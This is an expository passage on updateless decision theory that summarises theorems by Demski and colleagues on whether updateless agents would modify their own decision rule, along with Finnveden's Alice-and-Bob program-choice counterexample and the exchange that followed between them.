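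The reading is harder to accept for mathematics, where the agent would have to care about worlds in which a false statement is true. One commenter on the post considers this a category mistake, because agents care about things in the world, and statements only describe those things.

### Whether updateless agents would keep their own rule

The case for never updating is stronger if updateless agents would not want to change their own decision rule. When Demski wrote the 2024 essay, nobody had published a proof that they would not. Demski suspected that an agent with a broad prior might modify itself out of ignorance.

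The following year, Demski and colleagues proved several results, including a theorem about agents that choose whole plans. It assumes that a plan's value depends only on what the agent ends up doing. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan leads to the same actions without it and is therefore equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

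Demski and colleagues therefore prove another theorem for the 2009 version of UDT, which considers one response at a time. The agent knows that it will follow its rule, but not which actions the rule will select. The proof needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response, and the agent must not underestimate how good its best later action will be, even though it doesn't know what that action is. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

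Both theorems are about expected utility under the agent's own prior. They give conditions under which an agent judging by that prior has no reason to abandon the rule, but they don't show that the prior is good.

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes a case in which an agent would not choose an updateless successor. Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a game for them. Each program can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can choose a program that never pays or one that follows an updateless form of evidential decision theory, and she thinks Bob is equally likely to choose either.

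If both choose the updateless program, the two programs will almost certainly act alike. Alice's updateless program would therefore pay, because it calculates that paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and refusing is worth about nothing. But Alice believes her choice of program is unrelated to anything on Bob's side. She expects to receive $5 on average whatever she chooses, so she picks the program that never pays and saves $1. Finnveden notes that the result could be very different if the programs could see each other.

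Alice follows ordinary evidential decision theory, but in the discussion of Demski's essay, Finnveden argued that the same problem probably arises for updateless agents. A later decision may be correlated with things that the earlier decision to self-modify is not correlated with, and the earlier self would then not want its successor to act on those correlations.

Demski replied that results about self-modification always depend on assumptions, and that this example needs one more, namely that an action has the same correlations as an earlier decision to force that action. The theorem for the 2009 version includes an assumption of this kind, and Alice's case violates it. If she forces her program to refuse, her expected payoff is $5, but if an updateless program refused by its own reasoning, Bob's would almost certainly refuse too, and she would get about nothing.

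Finnveden agreed that the assumption would defeat the counterexample, but doubted that it usually holds in practice. A human deciding how to program an AI may be correlated mainly with other humans and other evolved species, while a superintelligence making the corresponding choice a thousand years later may be correlated mainly with other superintelligences. Demski considers the assumption large but reasonable for testing whether a decision theory behaves sensibly in simple cases.
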